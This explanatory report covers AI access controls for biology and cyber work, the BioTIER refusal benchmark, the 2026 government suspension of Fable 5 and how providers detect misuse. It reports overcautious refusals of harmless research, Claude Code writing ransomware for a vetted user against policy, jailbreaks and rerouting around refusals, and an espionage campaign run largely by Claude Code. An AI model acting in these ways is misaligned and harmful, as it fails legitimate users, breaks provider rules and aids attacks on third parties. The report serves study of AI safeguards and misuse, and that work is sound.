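Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explained in September that members of the Life Sciences Verification Program use Mythos 5.1 for the research questions that Fable 5.1 passes to the Opus models. Anthropic does not train a separate model for scientists. It adjusts Mythos 5.1's biology safeguards for professional research and keeps all the model's other safeguards on.

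Anthropic worked with the US government to develop the program and enroll the first participants. In September only a set of US organizations had access to Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic was coordinating with the government to admit more, including foreign partners. Life scientists can now apply for access to the newer Mythos 5.2. Anthropic stores their traffic for the usual 30 days by default. Its temporary exception for customers with existing zero data retention agreements covers only the cyber program.

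The benefit to members is clearest in protein design. Many drugs work by attaching to a target in the body, and designing a protein that attaches tightly, called a binder, is often the first step in developing one. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design binders with open-source tools and sent the designs to two outside organizations for testing. Across 12 targets, nearly half of the designs worked, compared with the 10 to 15% that Anthropic calls typical. One target was a protein from the Nipah virus, which can kill people. A filter that blocked every mention of dangerous viruses would have stopped the work on this target, even though a binder to a viral protein could be the start of a treatment.

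### What BioTIER measures

Both companies have to decide which biology requests remain off limits after vetting. BioTIER is an attempt to draw that line in more detail. It is a set of 542 test requests, or prompts, from the biosecurity organization SecureBio. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote them, and every prompt went through three rounds of expert review. Marshall and colleagues sort the prompts by how much harm an answer could do:

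| Set | Prompts | What it covers | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | The narrow range of topics with the highest risk, such as getting around biosecurity checks | Nobody, except researchers testing whether developers have removed the material |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | General methods for working with viruses that someone could also misuse | Verified scientists with institutional oversight |
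| Related Biology | 144 | Ordinary biology, and general or widely known facts about risky subjects | Everyone |

The researchers gave each prompt to each of 52 models ten times, without jailbreaks or follow-up questions. Three other models judged by majority vote whether an answer contained what the user asked for. The researchers assumed the user was a member of the public, so a model should refuse the first two sets of prompts and answer the third.

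Refusal rates on the first two sets ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The best open-weight model refused 47.1%. Most models answered over 98% of the harmless prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%. The Claude models that refused over 90% of the risky prompts all answered fewer than 90% of the harmless ones, so no model did well on both kinds of prompt.

A middling score is hard to interpret because it combines two sets of prompts that need different policies. A model that refused every prompt in the catastrophic set and answered every one in the dual-use set would score 63%. Its developer might have decided to let anyone ask about common virology methods. Another model could get the same score while answering many of the catastrophic prompts.

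The scores also go out of date quickly. Marshall and colleagues tested four models again in July 2026, only weeks after the first test:

| Model | Risky prompts refused in May | Refused on July 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

The models had kept their names, but the providers had evidently changed something about how they ran them. None of Gemini's refusals in May came from a filter outside the model, but nearly all of them did in July. Anyone who used the May results to decide which models were safe enough would have been badly wrong about three of the four by July.

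One strict provider has limited effect when users can turn to other models. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 risky prompts, and trying five more models raised the total only to 388. These figures are an upper limit on the help available, since BioTIER does not measure whether the answers are correct. A weak model's answer may sound confident but fail in a laboratory.

More than two-fifths of the risky prompts that the four strictest models answered were on one topic, which the researchers keep secret. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that topic. SecureBio also tested a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* notes that the model occasionally gave potentially hazardous information when tested without its external filters.

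### Why verified researchers still face limits

Marshall and colleagues would open the middle set to verified scientists but keep the catastrophic set closed to almost everyone. They want developers to remove the catastrophic material from the training data and also have models refuse requests for it. Even in the middle set, they would allow restrictions on questions about select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the US government regulates most tightly.

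Their main reason is that the catastrophic set covers a tiny part of biomedical knowledge, so science loses little without it. The break-even formula supports the same conclusion. If only one honest user in ten benefits from an answer, the break-even harm per malicious user falls tenfold, from about 160,000 to 16,000 times the answer's benefit to one person.

The vetting itself may also fail. Marshall and colleagues name several obstacles:

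- Approved users may share their credentials.
- Institutions differ in how they oversee research and in how much monitoring they can do.
- An outsider may pose as a legitimate researcher.
- Proof of identity does not show what someone intends to do.

OpenAI's terms deal with the first two mainly by giving customers duties. Under Trusted Access for Biology Research, the customer must have channels for reporting misconduct, controls such as periodic access reviews, and someone responsible for watching for insider threats. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund. A drug company probably already has staff for this. In a small lab, the work may fall to one busy scientist, who is also the person least likely to suspect the students.

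Paperwork cannot solve the last problem, which is a strong argument for withholding the most dangerous answers even from verified users. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 withholds them through trained refusals, which a jailbreak can defeat. Marshall and colleagues propose the stronger protection of never teaching the model the dangerous knowledge, so that a jailbreak cannot easily recover it.

### The complaint about blocked work

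In June, pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported that Anthropic had promoted Fable 5 as a tool for drug discovery and that AI researchers immediately objected to the rerouting of biology and chemistry questions. Working scientists grew more frustrated over the summer. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* presented results from its Mythos and Opus models while the company was still blocking life-science research in its most capable model. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offered up to $50,000 in credits per project, but researchers in biology and chemistry could use only the Opus models.

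The loss may now be small for some work. In a 24-hour test of binder design, Anthropic scored Mythos 5.2 at 85.1% and Opus 5.5 at 82.6%. But Opus ran without safeguards, so a scientist using the public version could do worse.

In BioTIER, most of the harmless prompts that the strictest Claude models refused were on subjects close to the dangerous ones, such as virology and biosafety. People who work to prevent outbreaks ask about those subjects routinely, so overcautious refusals probably affect them more than most biologists. Anthropic has already reduced the wrongful blocking of medical and school questions, but that is a separate problem.

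Marshall and colleagues accept that blocking useful research has a downside, but they argue that only a tiny part of biology needs blocking and that more precise rules could allow the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results give this some support. It refused 28 percentage points more of the risky prompts in July, while the share of harmless prompts it answered changed by no more than about two points. But it still refused far fewer risky prompts than the strictest Claude models, so its results don't show that a provider can refuse more than 90% of risky prompts without blocking more harmless work.

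The two sides also disagree about which mistake is worse. A wrongly refused scientist loses time and may find another tool, but a provider cannot take back an answer that helps someone start an epidemic. This difference in harm justifies strict rules for the catastrophic set. It is a much weaker reason to refuse general virology questions, because the answers are in textbooks.

### Specialized biological models

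Some biological models predict the shape of a protein or generate new protein or DNA sequences rather than hold conversations, and their input may be only another sequence. Developers can't easily train such a model to refuse malicious requests, because the input may contain no sign of what the user wants. Managed access would instead rely on vetting users, as in Shevlane's structured access.

Restricting every such tool would hold up much harmless research, so someone has to choose which ones to control. Marshall and colleagues point to an index in which the research organization RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience assess biological tools by capability, potential for misuse, accessibility and technical maturity. Accessibility matters because anyone can already download many of these tools. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, working only from public code, made seven open-source protein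 and genomics models run up to 2.5 times faster.

General models are also becoming able to do the work of specialized tools. In June, OpenAI compared GPT-Rosalind-5.5 with a free DNA-design tool, and the model fell well short of the 80% win rate that OpenAI had set as the threshold for significant ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that by November the general GPT-6 models could design proteins using reasoning and code, and that laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets. Access rules written only for specialized biological models would not cover these general models.

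## The case for wider release and the case for government approval

In the programs described so far, the company that sells a model mostly decides who gets the less restricted version. Some critics of this arrangement want strong models released widely, with few limits on access, while others want governments to approve releases, and sometimes to approve the customers as well.

### What a model cannot see

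*AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a leading argument for wide release. Its main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may mention only an urgent deadline and an attached file, as many honest emails do. The harm is in the attachment, which the criminal has no reason to show the model. To avoid ever helping with phishing, a model would have to refuse to write emails.

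Narayanan and Kapoor find the same problem with biological weapons and disinformation. Someone building a biological weapon would mostly ask general questions about bioengineering. Someone spreading disinformation can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later. Neither needs a jailbreak, so training the model to resist jailbreaks would not stop them.

They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. Otherwise, they want the main defenses placed where attacks arrive, such as email scanners and lists of malicious websites, which work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. They would also judge each release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing models and other technology. Using this measure, they and a larger group of researchers had concluded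 that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, but substantial risk in sexual images made without the subject's consent.

The phishing example is out of date because it assumes that the model does only one step of the job, as most models did in 2024. An agent that writes the email, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords can detect the harmful part too. A criminal can still split the work among several models, but then has to do more of it by hand. The finding on software flaws is also out of date for the strongest models, since Mythos 5 built working Firefox exploits ten times as often as Opus 4.8. Marginal risk is still a sensible measure, but the results are now less reassuring.

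Defenses outside the model also work better against some attacks than others. A spam filter can catch a new phishing email within seconds, but the usual defense against a newly found software flaw is a patch, which takes much longer to reach users.

Narayanan and Kapoor still emphasize outside defenses. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), written with Rishi Bommasani, they call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but consider societal resilience the most neglected defense.

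Their 2024 essay only partly supports publishing model weights. They acknowledged that the provider of a closed model can review hundreds of requests from one account, which reveal far more than a single message, and can sometimes connect them to a real attack. This favors offering strong models through an API with fewer refusals and good monitoring. They also noted that there was no reliable evidence of how well such monitoring worked, because developers disclosed so little about it.

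### Who gets stopped at the gate

In April 2026, Anthropic's safeguards blocked a request from Graham Helton, who works in offensive security. He had asked Claude Code, the company's coding tool, about new settings for git hooks, which are small scripts that run automatically when programmers record changes to their code. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) reproduces the error message, which directed him to the Cyber Verification Program and suggested an older model in the meantime.

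Anthropic approved him a few days later for dual-use work, but not for writing ransomware. Claude Code then wrote ransomware for him anyway. Helton called the controls "more of a suggestion" and said the verification process "wasn't exactly robust."

The safeguards had blocked a harmless question, and after a few days of vetting they allowed something Anthropic prohibits for everyone. That is a bad result for both defenders and the public, but it is one person's experience with an early version of the program, which Anthropic has since reorganized. Helton does not conclude that everyone should have these models. He compares the program to banks' identity checks and wonders whether it exists to prevent crime or to protect Anthropic from lawsuits.

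Small firms complain instead that even neutral rules favor large companies. A bank can assign someone to collect certificates, run background checks and manage laptops, but meeting the same conditions could take the five-person testing firm in the earlier example much of a month. Helton got in quickly, but he joined a tier meant for a wider range of people, and the stricter conditions came later.

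People who are blocked can also move to open-weight models, as Hugging Face did during its July break-in. Advocates of wide release point out that the provider can then no longer monitor them at all. Driving honest users away does only harm, but attackers may have to settle for a weaker tool, which is what the restriction was meant to achieve. How much weaker depends on how far open-weight models lag behind.

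### How the companies answer

OpenAI and Anthropic agree with much of the argument about context, but they conclude that if a prompt does not show who is asking or whether they have permission, the provider should find out through vetting. A client's written authorization is the kind of context that Narayanan and Kapoor say a model lacks.

Anthropic also defends the number of harmless requests that Fable 5 blocks, saying it accepted these false positives so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available. It had kept Mythos Preview from the public in April, so the realistic alternative to a heavily guarded Fable 5 may have been no public release. This is a reasonable answer to a programmer annoyed by a blocked request, but a less satisfying one to someone who doubts that Anthropic should be deciding how dangerous the model is.

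The companies can also point out that their lower tiers and Anthropic's code scanner give small defenders some help, but neither gives a freelance penetration tester what a large firm's red team can get.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Supporters of government approval worry more about the company's incentives. An AI company profits from a release, but if it misjudges the danger, much of the harm falls on people who never used the model. In June 2026, the US government overruled a company's judgment for the first time, forcing two models off the market.

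Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Amazon researchers then reported the jailbreak described earlier, in which Fable 5 found several software flaws and demonstrated an exploit for one. Anthropic described the method as essentially asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix any flaws. The government learned of the report and considered it a national security concern.

On June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern, and the government had provided only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak.

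The order took effect immediately, and because Anthropic could not check nationality, it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. Weaker models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same work in Anthropic's tests, so the company concluded that the method had unlocked only routine defensive work that Fable 5 normally blocked as a precaution.

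Anthropic nevertheless worked with the government on the new classifier, which blocked the method but produced more false positives. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, considered both versions extraordinarily strong.

On June 26, the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The government lifted the export controls on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide on July 1. Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5, including for its foreign partners.

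Anthropic also promised to work more closely with the government, offering early access to major new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for testing.

### What each side concluded

Anthropic thought the order was a mistake. It argued that every model has some narrow jailbreaks, so withdrawing a model because of one would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied the same standard to every company. People who favor wide release also see the episode as a warning about access restrictions in general. Honest users lost the model for almost three weeks and got back a version that blocked more of their work, while an attacker could have found the same flaws with GPT-5.5.

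The government also has a case. Within three days of launch, outsiders had bypassed what Anthropic called its strongest safeguards, and officials could not immediately know how serious the bypass was. The evidence that it was minor comes mainly from Anthropic, which wanted to resume sales. It is normal to suspend a medicine or an aircraft temporarily while someone checks a possible fault.

But a ban on foreigners was a strange response to a jailbreak, because a jailbreak works just as well for an American. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, American criminals could have kept using Fable 5 while security workers in allied countries lost access.

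Export-control law was also a strained legal basis, according to an essay on executive power in the Harvard Law Review. The answers a model might give do not exist yet, and the Commerce Department's export bureau has said that potential access does not count as a release. The department could instead have tried to control the model itself as a listed item, but in 2025 the administration had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights. *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026) adds that export controls have historically worked much worse for software and data than for physical goods.

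Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "the worst version" of a licensing regime. It criticized the government for acting after release, without formal tests or an agreed threshold. The administration was also in a long-running dispute with Anthropic, which made it hard to tell whether safety was its real reason for acting.

These critics may still accept some government control over releases. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a law sets out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. Much of the disagreement over June is therefore about how the government used its power, and only partly about whether it should have any.

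### Voluntary review in theory and practice

The administration had already planned a gentler procedure. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directed agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities and assigned the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models."

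A developer can ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government up to 30 days of access before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in the section containing these provisions authorizes mandatory licensing.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public could wait considerably longer. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

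It soon became doubtful that the process was voluntary. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch but was limiting it at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not want such a process to become the long-term default. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8.

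In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) argues that this settled whether the government was singling out Anthropic or starting a policy for the whole industry. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was dictating which organizations could use the newest models. A White House official replied that the administration did not approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had already written that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5," in a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

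Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the fullest argument that this is licensing in practice. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, even though no single step created a licensing regime. He sees the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer.

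Nothing published shows that officials threatened OpenAI, but a company that has just seen a competitor's main product disappear on a Friday evening will probably not treat the next request as optional. An informal arrangement is also hard to challenge in court. Just Security argued in June that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system that had no basis in law, but a company's agreement to a request leaves a court much less to block.

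The administration finished the framework on August 1 and showed it to selected technology companies, mostly leaving out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

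US officials and Anthropic jointly review individual applications for Specialized Access, which gives the government some part in deciding who can use Mythos to test power grids and payment systems. The officials may know things about an applicant or a threat that Anthropic does not. Joint review also means that a foreign government would help review an application from a team testing a European power grid.

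### Three bills in Congress

By December 2026, members of Congress had three serious proposals to give government review a legal basis. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

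Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would restrict releases the most, by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalizing what the administration already does. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some harms to third parties, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

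A law could fix several of the problems from June. Conner wants any power to restrict a model to be temporary and to come with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overturn the decision. Anthropic also wants legislation that applies equally to all leading developers.

The new regulator would still need to decide what it was approving. To treat Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differently, it would have to examine Fable 5's classifiers and Anthropic's vetting of Mythos customers, and check them again whenever Anthropic changed either.

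### Secrecy, delay and foreign defenders

The government has a good reason to keep its cyber tests secret. If it published them, developers could train their models to do well or badly on them, and attackers might learn which abilities worried officials most. This does not justify hiding the procedure, the deadlines or the way to appeal. The European Union's AI Act, for example, publicly sets out the AI Office's powers to evaluate general-purpose models.

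Secrecy also makes favoritism harder to detect. Conner imagines an administration giving one political party early access before an election and refusing it to the other. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that officials could make approval depend on concessions unrelated to safety. Neither offers evidence that such abuse has happened. But officials, like companies, have their own interests, so letting them decide instead helps only if someone else can check their decisions.

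The delays so far have been modest. Twelve days passed between GPT-5.6's limited release and its clearance, and Fable 5 was unavailable for 19. A 30-day review matters more when defenders have only a short lead. In June, Anthropic expected other companies to match its restricted models within 6 to 12 months, so the review would use up between a twelfth and a sixth of that time before most partners could start looking for flaws. The share would be larger if Chinese developers are close behind, as a former Pentagon official quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* suspects.

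Reviews could also take longer if the government lacks the people to do them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a required government test is effective only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every major release. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, said in comments quoted by PYMNTS that the current administration had not hired the necessary experts and had ended up with an "almost vibes-based system." An understaffed regulator may hold up safe models or approve dangerous ones after a superficial check.

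The exclusion of foreign defenders is the hardest part of the June order to justify. Nationality is a very weak indicator of whether someone is malicious, so a rule based on it turns away a huge number of honest users for each attacker it stops. Americans also lose some of the benefit, because a German researcher who fixes a flaw in open-source software protects its users in both countries. Hostile intelligence services, which a government might reasonably worry about, are the users best able to get around the rule by posing as a legitimate American company.

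The order may also have lasting effects. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defense think tank RUSI, argues that the order showed allies they could lose access to an American model overnight. It predicts that this will strengthen British and EU efforts to build their own models and push other countries toward open-weight ones, including Chinese models such as Qwen. If defenders abroad switch to these models, American companies will be able to vet and monitor fewer of them, and the US government will have less influence over what they can do.

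## How well providers recognize misuse

Every approach to access depends on whether a provider can tell when someone is misusing its model. A company that vets its users still has to spot the ones it should not have trusted, and a company that refuses fewer requests from everyone has more to watch for. Governments also rely on companies for much of what they know about misuse. Real-time classifiers stop some requests as they arrive, but working out who is behind them usually takes an investigation, and by then the model may already have helped that person.

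### From a lead to a ban

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists four sources of leads: detection tools, the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a collection of cases from December 2025 to August 2026, has examples of several. One investigation began when a biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The investigative project All Eyes on Wagner tipped Anthropic off about a Russian propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic. A tip from OpenAI about repeat offenders on its platform led Anthropic to a campaign in Kenya. Anthropic found the other seven of the collection's nine influence operations itself.

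An account can contain thousands of messages, so investigators need a shorter record of what the user was doing. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes how Anthropic produced one for each of 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The team summarized each account's activity, identified the techniques in the summary, and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods. This gave the team 13,873 observations it could count and compare across accounts.

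They also gave each account a risk score out of 100. Up to 35 points are for the user's intent, skill and attempts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model and its interface could contribute, and up to 30 for actual or potential impact. Claude grades the user's skill from the prompts, and Anthropic's safety classifiers supply part of the impact score, so a classifier's mistake can affect the ranking.

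The number of techniques on an account correlated only weakly with its score (0.27). The kind of help the user wanted was more informative. Fifty-four users had the model assist with lateral movement (spreading from one compromised machine to others in the same network), and they averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for all users. An investigator short of time should probably look at those users before the ones who used the most techniques.

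Investigators then look for other accounts that belong to the same people. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. Sometimes a single detail connects an account to known activity. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. Anthropic connected about 70 seemingly independent news sites to one Claude account because they all ran on the same hosting setup.

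Investigators need more judgment when the links between accounts are weaker. In OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), investigators matched text from a group of ChatGPT accounts to posts on X. Other X accounts, which were spreading a false story about a ChatGPT data leak, had reposted some of this material. Accounts from both groups had also quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours of each other. OpenAI concluded that the two groups were probably one network. It also found an image that had appeared in an older Chinese operation, but decided this was not enough to prove a connection.

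Providers often rely on users' carelessness to identify the people behind an account. The operators of three Iranian campaigns used foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which hide a user's location, but told Claude where they worked and what their jobs were. A provider can still ban an account without knowing who owns it, as Anthropic did with a user in China who was drafting specifications for an anti-torpedo weapon.

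After a ban, Anthropic builds automated detections for the behavior it saw. Google uses what it learns from such cases to improve its classifiers and train the model to refuse similar requests, according to the February edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Both companies share information with others in the industry. This follow-up work may be more useful than the ban, because organized users come back quickly. The operator behind the blocked grant application regained access within days and, within weeks, was using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities.

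### Why most alarms are false

Because misuse is rare, false alarms outnumber real ones for investigators, as they do for real-time classifiers. For example, if 100 out of 10 million conversations were malicious, a detector that caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest would raise 95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Fewer than 1 alarm in 100 would be real.

A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If it keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, about 86 true and 100 false alarms remain, so 46% are real. At ten minutes per alarm, reviewers would need about 31 hours to review them, instead of nearly 1,700 without the second check.

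The same calculation is easier to extend with odds. Each check multiplies the odds that a conversation is malicious by a ratio:

new odds = old odds × (share of malicious conversations flagged ÷ share of harmless conversations flagged)

The odds start at about 1 to 100,000. The first check multiplies them by 0.95/0.001, or 950, and the second by 0.90/0.01, or 90. The final odds are about 0.86 to 1, which is the same 46% probability.

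Using a second check to filter out false alarms works only if its mistakes are independent of the first check's, and they rarely are, because both checks usually read the same text. A student's homework on how malware hides from antivirus software may look like an attack to both a small classifier and a larger model. The harmless conversations that reach the second check are also the ones that looked most suspicious to the first, so an error rate measured on ordinary traffic doesn't apply to them. If the second check wrongly keeps 20% of these harder cases, many more harmless conversations stay flagged than that error rate would suggest.

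| | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Second check with independent errors | about 86 | about 100 | 46% |
| Second check that keeps 20% of false alarms | about 86 | about 2,000 | 4% |

The two checks may also agree more often about the real attacks, but even if the second check kept all 95 true alarms, only 4.5% of the remaining alarms would be real.

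A different kind of evidence helps more. Suppose investigators find that an account is linked to a known phishing address, and that such links are 100 times as common among malicious users as among honest ones. This would raise the probability in the last row from 4% to about 81%. VPN use would raise it much less, since many honest people use VPNs.

The assumed false-alarm rate may be generous. On ordinary coding prompts, Google DeepMind's detector for Gemini had seven times that rate.

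A false alarm takes a reviewer a few minutes to check, but an honest user can lose an account if the company acts on it. Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 banned accounts and 35,000 appeals for the first half of that year. For the second half, the blog post *Anthropic bans can hit teams APIs and billing separately* quotes Anthropic's figures as 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 successful appeals, so about 3% of appeals succeeded. That is not the error rate for bans, because most banned users never appealed and many may have broken rules unrelated to attacks, such as the ban on use from certain countries.

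### What the companies have caught

The companies publish only a small part of what they find, and they count it differently. Anthropic's cyber study covers 832 accounts, while OpenAI's June 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, covers ten operations, each of which may include many accounts. Google mostly writes about named hacking groups. These figures can't be meaningfully added together, but the individual cases show how long misuse can last and how much help people got from the models.

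In one of the most damaging cases in Anthropic's collection, a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys. The activist wrote a program that searched public software packages for exposed keys, tested them, and rotated among them so that the traffic blended in with the rightful owners' traffic. Checking those owners' identities would not have revealed the attacker.

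The activist got into at least 14 of 42 targets. Claude helped write and debug an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, which worked on at least four sites. Anthropic thinks campaigns like this would have needed a team of skilled people a year earlier. That seems plausible, but nobody ran the same campaign without a model, so how much Claude helped is an investigator's estimate.

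The biology cases show classifiers working and also their limits. The blocked grant application concerned experiments that could have made the chikungunya virus more dangerous. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform sent its traffic through US servers and used a zero data retention service to hide the content. Its developer also set it up to reroute requests to more permissive models when Claude would refuse them. Claude wrote much of the rerouting code because the developer had presented it as a fix for excessive refusals.

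In another investigation that May, Anthropic found a researcher who had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning bird flu experiments. Classifiers on stronger models had confined this work to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these two models gave limited help, mostly clerical support with data analysis and study design. The safeguards on the stronger models appear to have worked, but the researcher still got weeks of assistance. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in these cases meant any harm.

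Influence operations tend to produce a lot of text and attract few readers. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill 70 linked news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of them got little visible response. Anthropic says it stopped the operation early, which is true in terms of readership, though the number of articles makes the claim less convincing. OpenAI's June 2026 report describes campaigns that criticized US data centers and tariffs, and most of their posts also got little or no engagement.

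Exceptions usually occur where the operator already has a way to reach people. Russian state media used Claude as an editor and broadcast some of the results. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026) describes an Iranian campaign that used ChatGPT to edit and pitch nearly 100 articles, which real news outlets published under the names of invented journalists. The Russian think tank in the same report relied less on AI for its publications. Much of its material came from employees who apparently did not know whom they were working for, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

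Cyber misuse also appears to be growing more serious. Guru and colleagues rated 33% of users as medium risk or higher in the first half of their study and 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They also included only accounts with enough detail to map, so the percentage could change if different kinds of account began to leave detailed records, even if attackers behaved as before.

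### The espionage campaign of November 2025

The most disputed case is GTG-1002, a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers ran Claude Code on a computer set up for security testing and connected it to standard hacking tools. Guru and colleagues report that the AI then worked largely by itself. It scanned dozens of internet-facing services, exploited a flaw in a public web server to reach the victim's internal systems, collected keys and login tokens there, and used them to move further into the network. It also decided what to try next without waiting for instructions. People chose the overall aims and directed the final download of stolen data.

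The campaign compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. It got the maximum risk score of 100, although it used only 30 of the cataloged techniques. Dozens of medium-risk users each used about as many. The attackers stood out because they had built software that let the model carry out one step after another.

Anthropic originally estimated that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work. Some outside security researchers doubted this because they could not get nearly as much out of the same models. They also complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the network addresses, file names and other traces that would let defenders look for the same attackers. Anthropic had acknowledged that Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a secret discovery, so someone had to check its results.

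In February 2026, Google wrote of the same period that it had not yet seen government-backed hackers or influence operators achieve "breakthrough capabilities". It mostly described productivity gains, such as faster research on targets and better phishing messages. This does not contradict Anthropic's account, because Google was writing mainly about Gemini and the spies had used Claude, but it suggests that the campaign was unusual at the time.

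Later reports have made Anthropic's account easier to believe. Its September 2026 collection describes several more groups that let AI agents run large parts of an attack, and lists indicators of compromise for many of them. Part of the collection also matches outside work, since it describes a method that one Russian group used to infect hotel guests' devices, which Microsoft had reported in July. Google subtitled the November 2026 edition of its tracker "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". Confirming the 80 to 90% figure would still require the full logs.

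### What threat reports cannot show

A threat report contains only misuse that someone noticed. It can show that a provider caught 50 operations, but not whether there were 60 or 6,000. Outside tips could give a rough estimate of the share a provider catches. If journalists and other companies point a provider to ten operations and it had already found six of them, it probably catches around 60% of the operations that outsiders can see. Providers report some of the tips that led to new discoveries, but they would also have to publish how many tips described operations they already knew about. Even then, the estimate would leave out operations that nobody noticed.

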